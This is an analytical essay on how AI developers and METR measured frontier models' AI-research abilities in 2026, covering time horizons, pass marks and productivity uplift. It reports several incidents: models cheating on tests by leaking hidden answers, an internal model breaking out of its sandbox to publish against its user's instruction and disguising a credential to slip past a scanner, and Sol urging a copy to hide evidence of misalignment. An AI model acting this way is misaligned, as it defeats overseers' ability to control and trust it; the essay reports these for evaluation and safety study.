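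A demonstration at the launch seems to contradict this. A researcher gave Sol a vague prompt, and Sol found the training settings, chose the chips and ran the post-training of Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. One OpenAI researcher said that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close". According to The Decoder, her colleague Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training and that Sol had to adapt them. He thought the job would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol was therefore adapting a working recipe, while the benchmark tests whether a model can devise one. The demonstration is good evidence of uplift. It also somewhat weakens the case for "below High", since adapting a known recipe is the kind of job one would give a mid-career engineer.

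No independent test supported OpenAI's claim that Sol was below High. Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't rely on its own measurement, so METR (2026) used benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend instead. It concluded that Sol did not reach "Critical", the level above High, which leaves open whether Sol reached High. In August, OpenAI also claimed that updated versions of Sol and Luna were below High.

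### Astra's 32 bugs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, uses the same five tests. Astra solved 78.05 percent of the debugging problems, which corresponds to 32 out of 41. OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement on Sol but says it is still below the company's "indicative threshold" for High. The text doesn't give the threshold's value.

The threshold must be between 33 and 41 bugs, so Astra missed it by at most nine. The sample is also small. If the 41 bugs are typical of OpenAI's bugs, Astra's true success rate could be from about 63 to 88 percent. A threshold of 80 or 85 percent would fall within that range, so a different set of 41 bugs might have put Astra above it.

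OpenAI describes Astra's kernel work as strong and says Astra beats Sol at NanoGPT. It doesn't repeat its criticism of the models' narrow strategies on PostTrainBench Lite, say whether Astra has overcome the problem, or explain how the five results combine into a verdict. A single clear failure is arguably enough, because a good research engineer would pass all five tests, but 32 out of 41 isn't a clear failure when OpenAI doesn't state the pass mark.

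OpenAI does this more openly in the biology section of the same card. On a virology test, it sets the mark at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and reports that Astra scored 55.78 percent. It also counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate of what the model knows. The self-improvement section contains no such adjustment. Showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound on its capability, but OpenAI warns in the introduction to both sections that its scores are a lower bound, since better prompts, longer runs or another harness might raise them.

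The cybersecurity results show how quickly a rule-out claim can become outdated. In June, OpenAI had Sol search for unknown flaws in well-protected software for days at a time. Sol found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI counted as evidence that it had not reached the Critical level. Sol's main weakness was in judging which leads deserved more work. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra had built a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. The browser build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

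Claims about research also rest mainly on models' poor judgement about what to pursue. Progress may be slower in research than in cyberattacks, because an attack either works or it doesn't, and research seldom gives an agent such a clear signal. Even so, the weakness that kept Sol below Critical no longer supported that classification for the next model.

### Whether a low score could be deliberate

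All of these scores would be invalid if the models held back in tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. The model underperformed only when it had an explicit goal that required it to. Sol's accuracy did not drop in the same kind of test. Apollo also found that when Sol seemed to recognise an evaluation, it was often wrong about what the evaluation was for.

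OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being caught. Britain's AI Security Institute measured two abilities that would help a model hide its intentions. Astra could solve maths problems without writing out its reasoning at a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It also followed instructions about the content of its written reasoning in 93 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, and it noted that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training.

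Nothing in these results suggests that Astra held back on the research tests, where it did better than Sol. The usual check for sandbagging is to read the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but finding no signs of it there is less reassuring when the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's framework gives two remedies, stronger elicitation or a cautious upper bound, but OpenAI reports neither for Astra's research tests.

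### The automated research intern

Three days after the Astra card, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can handle clearly specified research problems under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. An intern who needs direction is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so the claim is compatible with the card.

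OpenAI supports the claim mostly with figures on how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of model time a day at list prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

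That is a fair reading, but High requires only the effect of one good assistant per researcher, not replacement. Such an assistant would add one day of engineering for each day of research. At 3.1 agent days per human day, the agents would have that effect if an hour of agent time were as useful as about 20 minutes of an engineer's. OpenAI doesn't estimate the true value, which may be much lower because agents can spend hours waiting, repeating each other's work or producing things nobody uses. Such an estimate would be more direct evidence about the threshold than any of the five tests, since the threshold concerns how much the model helps.

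OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed at real work. It used an AI classifier to judge whether researchers' sessions from January to July succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the sessions by how long the task would take a person. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

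This gives an upper limit on how often the agents succeeded alone. If *s* is the share of these tasks that succeeded and *i* the share of successes with an intervention, the unaided success rate is

*s* × (1 − *i*).

Since *i* is more than one half, the result is less than one half even if every task succeeded, and it would be below 35 percent if 70 percent succeeded. By the strict definition of long-horizon autonomy, the agents therefore completed fewer than half of these day-long tasks.

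Some interventions were surely unnecessary, for instance when a researcher changed a preference halfway through, and the agents might have succeeded without them. But leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the open-ended work, where one would expect agents to do worst. Longer tasks presumably required more help, since OpenAI says the need for steering rises with complexity, and its definition of an intern includes tasks of several days. The data also end in July, before Astra's release. They are still the most useful evidence OpenAI has published about its agents' limits, because they cover many real tasks.

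The intern claim is therefore mainly about uplift. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimated a 43 percent chance that the announcement would meet its own research-intern milestone, because that milestone requires the system to be autonomous.

OpenAI's records of what the agents were doing are harder to interpret. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, and writing code for research and infrastructure had been the largest category in January. This fits the view that people make the decisions, but it doesn't show that the agents plan badly, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

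### What internal use revealed

In its March card, OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking had the long-range autonomy needed to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. It based this partly on internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, a similar model, which had shown limited coherence and had trouble keeping to a goal.

About two months later, OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group of staff used it. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour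 finding a weakness in the sandbox that cut it off from the outside world, then published the results on GitHub. In another, it disguised a login credential to get the credential past a security scanner.

OpenAI's earlier tests had revealed neither kind of behaviour. Previous models had usually given up when they met such a barrier, so some of their apparent obedience was due to a lack of persistence. If a weak model passes an alignment test because it gives up, the result provides little assurance about a stronger model.

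Running more short tests would not have helped. A hundred half-hour tests total 50 hours, but each would have ended before the model found the weakness. A test also has to judge the whole run, since several acceptable steps can add up to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer. A pre-release evaluation can therefore support claims only about runs of roughly the length it covers.

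OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the entire run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about, but tests built from past incidents can't show what an even more persistent model would do.

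OpenAI concludes that developers should combine pre-release tests with limited, monitored use and be ready to withdraw a model. But monitored use produces evidence only after the model has access to real systems. In its July 20 post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. OpenAI later disclosed that on the same day it had shut down the service that ran its training environments, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Those agents may not have been the same model, but the coincidence shows that a few weeks without a serious incident establish little.

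The contest entry is also evidence about research ability. The model had invented a schedule for lowering the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The contribution was small and the problem had an exact score, but unlike the papers in the NeurIPS study, the work was both original and held up. OpenAI discusses the episode only as a safety failure and doesn't relate it to the self-improvement threshold.

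### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the critical levels, to give itself time to prepare. A score below the alert threshold supports the claim that the model is below the critical level, provided that the tests resemble the work in question and the company sets the alert threshold low enough.

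Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. According to FutureSearch, the model card lists the levels for both automating and accelerating AI research as "CCL not reached", and the company remains significantly short of its alert thresholds. FutureSearch estimates about a 31 percent chance that the company will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

A reader can't tell from the verdict alone how far the model is from the level. The level for acceleration is especially hard to assess from a model's scores, because it concerns how people's use of the model changes the pace of progress. A model might trigger no alert on research tasks and still speed up the work of many engineers, as OpenAI's figures on agent use suggest.

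### How much each developer publishes

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a good deal about research ability, but only Anthropic presents most of it as support for its threshold claim.

| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | Pass marks, many with an estimate of human hours | Five tests, with a human record for one; no stated value for the debugging threshold |
| Staff judgement | Surveys of 16 to 18 people for three models | General impressions, in the September post |
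| Failures in real work | Detailed examples for two models, and counts for Mythos 5 | Intervention rate for tasks of 4 to 8 hours, in the September post |
| Pace of progress | AECI and an estimate of the effect of staff productivity | Agent use and experiments per researcher, in the September post |
| Outside assessment | METR's review of the February risk report and its tests of Mythos 5 | METR's judgement that Sol was below Critical; none in Astra's self-improvement section |

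In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's card "a light read" and says it lacks much of what Anthropic includes. He still accepts that Sol's progress in AI research was incremental, partly because Anthropic had already tested Mythos, a stronger model, so thoroughly. That is a sensible inference for an outsider, but OpenAI's claim then relies partly on a competitor's evidence, and the same reasoning won't work for a model that is ahead of everyone else's.

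Anthropic gives more evidence, but its conclusions are still not secure. METR had seen the answer options in the Opus 4.6 survey, so it could show that the survey was badly designed, and readers can question the AECI estimates because Anthropic publishes their uncertainty. OpenAI's claim about Astra is harder to criticise because readers who don't know the pass mark can't work out how close the model came to it. OpenAI already has the pass mark and the intervention rates, and could easily add both to the card.

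## May to November 2026: task-length measurement reaches the end of its range

Readers who don't know a developer's pass marks could still compare its models with other companies' on METR's time-horizon graph, because METR gives every model the same tasks. This became much harder on May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR put the model's 50 percent horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

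### Why the estimate has no upper limit

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and others that it mostly fails, and Mythos Preview failed too few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes about 30 hours. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 tasks.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are five 20-hour tasks. A model tries each one once, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. On METR's curve, its odds on each of these tasks equal its horizon divided by 20 hours, so the number of failures determines the best-fitting horizon.

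| Failures on five 20-hour tasks | Success rate | Best-fitting horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 13 hours |
| 2 | 60% | 30 hours |
| 1 | 80% | 80 hours |
| 0 | 100% | No finite value |

With no failures, the results set no upper limit on the model's horizon, since 1,000 hours fits them better than 100, and 10,000 fits better still. The five successes do set a lower limit, because a model with a horizon below 24 hours would have less than a 5 percent chance of solving all five tasks.

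METR's actual calculation also uses the shorter tasks, but these can't establish how the model performs on the longest ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at about 4 hours. If the curve passes through that point, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours implies a 35 percent success rate on 30-hour tasks, and a 50 percent horizon of 55 hours implies 58 percent. Telling those two rates apart would take nearly 30 independent 30-hour tasks, which is about as many tasks as METR has of eight hours or more.

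In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) compares this with how ordinary tests saturate. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the best models' scores bunched together between 88 and 93 percent, partly because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no maximum score, so it can keep rising after the suite has become too easy, and the only sign of this is a wider interval. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed that model's estimate, which was about 14.5 hours before METR's March correction, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

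### What a lower bound can support

The 16 hours in "at least 16 hours" is the point above which METR doesn't trust its scale, not a statistical lower limit. The 95 percent interval starts at 8.5 hours, which is the more cautious figure for what Mythos Preview can do at a minimum.

Even a lower bound of 8.5 hours is good evidence that a model has reached Anthropic's old threshold for software tasks of two to eight hours. A lower bound can therefore show that safeguards are due. It can also refute a claim that a model can't do tasks beyond a certain length.

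Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound on it. METR's November 2025 argument depended on time horizons staying below 20 hours, so METR could not have repeated it for Mythos Preview, whose interval extends to 55 hours. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview was dangerous, but any assurance that it was safe had to come from other evidence.

The result is also weak evidence of a sudden leap. Mythos Preview's interval lies inside Opus 4.6's, although comparing the models directly would be more precise because both did the same tasks. Marcus points to a graph by Naam that shows Mythos Preview not far above the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers a broader range of abilities.

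### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite, and the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

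Suppose a model tries ten tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if evaluators exclude the four cheated tasks, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's 50 percent horizon for Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
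| Discard | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

Converting the success rates to time horizons magnifies the difference between them. If the ten tasks took 10 hours each and the model's odds of success fell as slowly with task length as those of Opus 4.6, the three rates would give horizons of about 2.4, 10 and 42 hours. Counting cheating as success raised Sol's horizon at least 24-fold, compared with only about 40 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

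Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The interval for the third figure, 71 hours, extends to over five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for measuring what a model accomplished, because a model that cheated didn't do the work. For a rule-out claim, however, it is the least cautious of the three rules, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. If models cheat mostly on hard tasks, the remaining tasks are too easy and the estimated horizon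 is too long. For Sol, discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

All three figures depend on how much cheating METR catches. METR says it normally runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review them. Undetected cheating counts as success, so even the lowest figure could be too high. METR also thinks the wording of the task and the harness's prompts affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions or environments that are harder to exploit might therefore produce a usable measurement, and would show whether Sol can solve the tasks without cheating.

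### How METR still reached a conclusion about Sol

METR concluded that Sol was below Critical and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. The conclusion follows only if those models couldn't fully automate research either.

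Anthropic makes the same kind of comparison between its own releases, and this one has the same weakness. The leading model on METR's graph was Mythos Preview, whose time horizon has no reliable upper limit, so METR had to rely on other evidence that the best models fell short, such as the poor strategic judgement it had described in its May report. The company under evaluation supplied the benchmark scores, and the trend is only an expectation of how good a new model should be.

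Still, the conclusion is probably right, because Critical and full automation are very demanding standards, and a rough estimate can show that a model is well short of them. The same evidence would be much too coarse to show whether Sol had reached High.

METR also took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that a company that notices and reports such behaviour would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

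A fall in detected incidents can mean either fewer incidents or worse detection, so both good and bad behaviour can be cause for concern. METR says that outsiders can't tell which from a conventional test before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The argument about Sol is also limited to overt misbehaviour, because catching a clumsy model gives little evidence of how many subtle incidents the monitors missed.

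### The cost of longer tasks

In March, a METR staff member doubted that adding longer tasks would fill the gap at the top of the suite for long. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* argues that agents would probably fail fewer than half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and that METR's evaluation team might struggle to create similar tasks that could measure those agents.

METR pays people at least $50 an hour for human baselines, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Only about half of the human attempts in the original study succeeded, so three successful baselines for one task would take about six attempts and cost up to $47,000. Thirty such tasks would cost around $1.4 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, but Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take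 part.

A reply under the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says that METR's incomplete set of baselines had already taken several researcher-years. It predicts that tasks will become exponentially harder to build, and also less valid, partly because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. A programmer on a month-long project asks colleagues questions and changes the plan, but a test needs a fixed specification. Tasks can also change after METR has timed people on them. For example, those that rely on websites may be easier or harder by the time an AI attempts them, according to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*.

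METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Joining short tasks together therefore wouldn't create a long one. An example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. By this standard, the Bun port was probably shorter than the year of engineering it replaced, since the agents translated many files at the same time.

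### Measuring the money instead of the hours

In July METR proposed a measure that doesn't require a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans and an AI agent achieve the same amount of improvement. The costs include human labour, the agent's running costs and computing power for experiments. Agents tend to be cheaper for small, easy improvements and people for large ones.

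METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

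Six models then started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, people would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

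The advantage of this method is that a better agent can get a higher score until the contest runs out of possible improvements. But the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. If people needed twice as much money as estimated for each 1 percent improvement, the agents would remain competitive at larger budgets. The result also comes from one problem with an exact score, so it provides little evidence of how well agents choose which problem to work on.

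METR used a cheaper version of the speedrun in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It had access for ten business days and gave the model five tasks (METR, 2026). It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not try to check Anthropic's claims about its own thresholds. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. One of the five tasks, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests reasoning using a set of arguments that already have ratings, and is very different from the programming tasks behind METR's well-known graph.

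### METR's November update

On November 20 METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". It covers public models and the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR found that models were still improving exponentially on some abilities.

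Mythos Preview failed too few tasks for METR to set an upper limit on the length of task it could complete. Longer tasks can restore that limit for a while, but it will only be as accurate as the estimates of how long the tasks take people. If the new estimates can be off by a factor of four, as in the earlier suite, a task rated at 160 hours, about a month of work, could take a person anywhere from 40 to 640 hours. That range is too wide to support a claim that a particular model can't do a month of work.

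Kinniment and colleagues also use a capability index called MCI. An index can rank models without anyone timing a human, which is useful because human times are expensive to collect, but its scores are harder to interpret than time horizons. A reader can imagine the kind of work a 20-hour horizon describes, but has to trust someone else's account of what a 20-point gain on an index means for a research job.

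The usefulness of both measures depends on how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best when a program can quickly check an answer. A new research direction may take months to evaluate, and if it fails, it may be unclear whether the idea or the execution was at fault. A model could therefore improve quickly on nearly everything METR can score automatically and much more slowly at choosing what to study.

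### Tasks that require judgement

METR included tasks meant to test that kind of choice. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the proposals. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless a proposal can meet the bar without being useful, for example if it is competent but a busy team would still not adopt it.

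The absence of any useful proposal is the kind of failure needed to rule out a capability. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, and a model that could replace them would surely propose a useful one occasionally. However, most first ideas by human researchers presumably go nowhere too, so the result would be more informative if compared with the share of human proposals that METR's staff find useful. The graders' own views on what their field needs may also have influenced their judgments. And if models went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year, they may not keep failing for much longer.

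In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be the same test that METR used for Opus 5.5 in September. A weakness at recognising bad arguments would fit the NeurIPS study, in which agents drew conclusions that their experiments didn't support. But philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is. If the correct scores are human ratings, as in the September data set, a model loses points whenever its standards differ from the raters', even when its own are defensible.

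Sayash Kapoor, who helped to run the NeurIPS study, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said researchers have much more work to do before they fully understand the problem. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. To make a claim about its next model, a developer needs to know both where current models are weak and how fast they are improving. Judgement tasks can show a weakness that the old suite missed, but the rate of improvement will be difficult to measure.

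### Horizons in real research work

Companies can avoid the artificial tasks by measuring how agents do on the work that staff give them. In November OpenAI published such figures for its own research. In October, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

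Naam uses the OpenAI data, along with similar data from Google, to argue that METR's graph badly misrepresents research work. He estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI estimate includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear requests and broken tools.

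Part of that gap was predictable, because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Dividing 33 by those ratios leaves a factor of about two to seven, which messier work and stricter judgements of success could plausibly explain. Naam also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from capability indexes, so he is comparing real work with an extrapolation. His figures are a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of what a model can do in a researcher's daily work, which METR also warns against, but they don't show that METR scored its own tasks wrongly.

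He also claims that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the graph suggests. Whether this is true depends on the success rate chosen. The last two rows of the table come from drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
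| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. The 80 percent values are rough because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group, but they agree with Naam's estimate for October. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

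Agents may fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. If a fixed share of requests is too vague for anyone to fulfil, the 80 percent horizon would stay short however good the agents became. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but the right size of the correction is uncertain. OpenAI could determine it by having experienced staff attempt a sample of the requests that agents failed.

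## August to December 2026: from working alone to speeding up research

Researchers can work much faster with an agent that cannot finish their tasks alone. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, but a person who has to step in twice during such a task may still save most of the day. Such time savings made little difference to risk arguments while they were small. In the second half of 2026, however, estimates of the speedup in AI research at Anthropic approached a factor of two, the level named in the company's threshold.

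Suppose half of a researcher's time goes into work that an AI makes ten times faster, and the AI is no help with the other half. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 5 = 55, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. If the AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

An AI that can't do a job alone can still speed it up. If it helps with half the work, the whole job can go at most twice as fast, however much the AI speeds up that half. If it makes 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast.

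METR (2026) had already objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked this kind of acceleration. If AI assistance is enough to cause runaway AI progress, documented failures at long tasks don't show that the risk is low, and the developer has to measure how fast its research is moving.

### What eight times as much code implies

In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in the years before 2026. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledged that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July 8 note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026).

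He starts from a standard economic model in which research requires both code and other work, such as thinking, writing and meetings. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the output of other work hasn't changed, the model gives

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code, which is above the limit of two in the earlier example. That example assumed that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so the other work would have kept staff from producing more than twice as much code. Either extra code can partly replace other work, for instance when running five experiments is easier than working out which one is best, or much of the code is worth little.

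Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The result hardly changes, as these values calculated from his model show.

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

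If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, and that frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel out.

The model is much more sensitive to the value of a line of code. AI systems may use more lines than a person for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the uplift to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase at Anthropic. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it,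 and more than tripled over the next two quarters. From what he had heard, the newer models were not much wordier than earlier ones.

Some of the code may also be barely useful. People who can get code with little effort ask for tools they would never have written by hand, and they may spend more time coding because it has become more fun, whereas Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most advances their research. His colleague Nate Rush, whom he quotes, thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7, which implies an uplift of only 1.6. The eightfold figure also covers everyone at Anthropic who contributes code, and Kwa acknowledges that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs.

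Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He says that others at METR disagree and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His argument is probably most useful for showing what to measure. Anthropic could ask reviewers to remove everything unnecessary from a sample of old and new code and compare what is left. That would settle more than refining the model further.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

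Even a reliable estimate of researcher uplift would not show how fast AI is progressing, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. If the exponent on labour were instead about 0.19, as Anthropic's April estimate implies, an uplift of 2.8 would make progress only 1.2 times as fast.

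Staff estimates have the same problem, and people can also mean different things by them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be as well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls such a gain very unlikely. The 130 employees in Anthropic's March survey, whose median estimate was fourfold, may have been sincerely answering an easier question, such as how much more they got done on tasks where they used the model.

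In informal Slack polls by October, Anthropic staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence. Even if every employee judged correctly, the poll can't show whether progress has doubled, because a 12-fold uplift would speed up progress 1.6 times with Anthropic's implied power and 3.9 times with Greenblatt's.

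### The August risk report, in public and in private

On August 14 Anthropic published its second company-wide risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says covers the period to July 15. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, now that its best research tests have saturated. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

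METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from this version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

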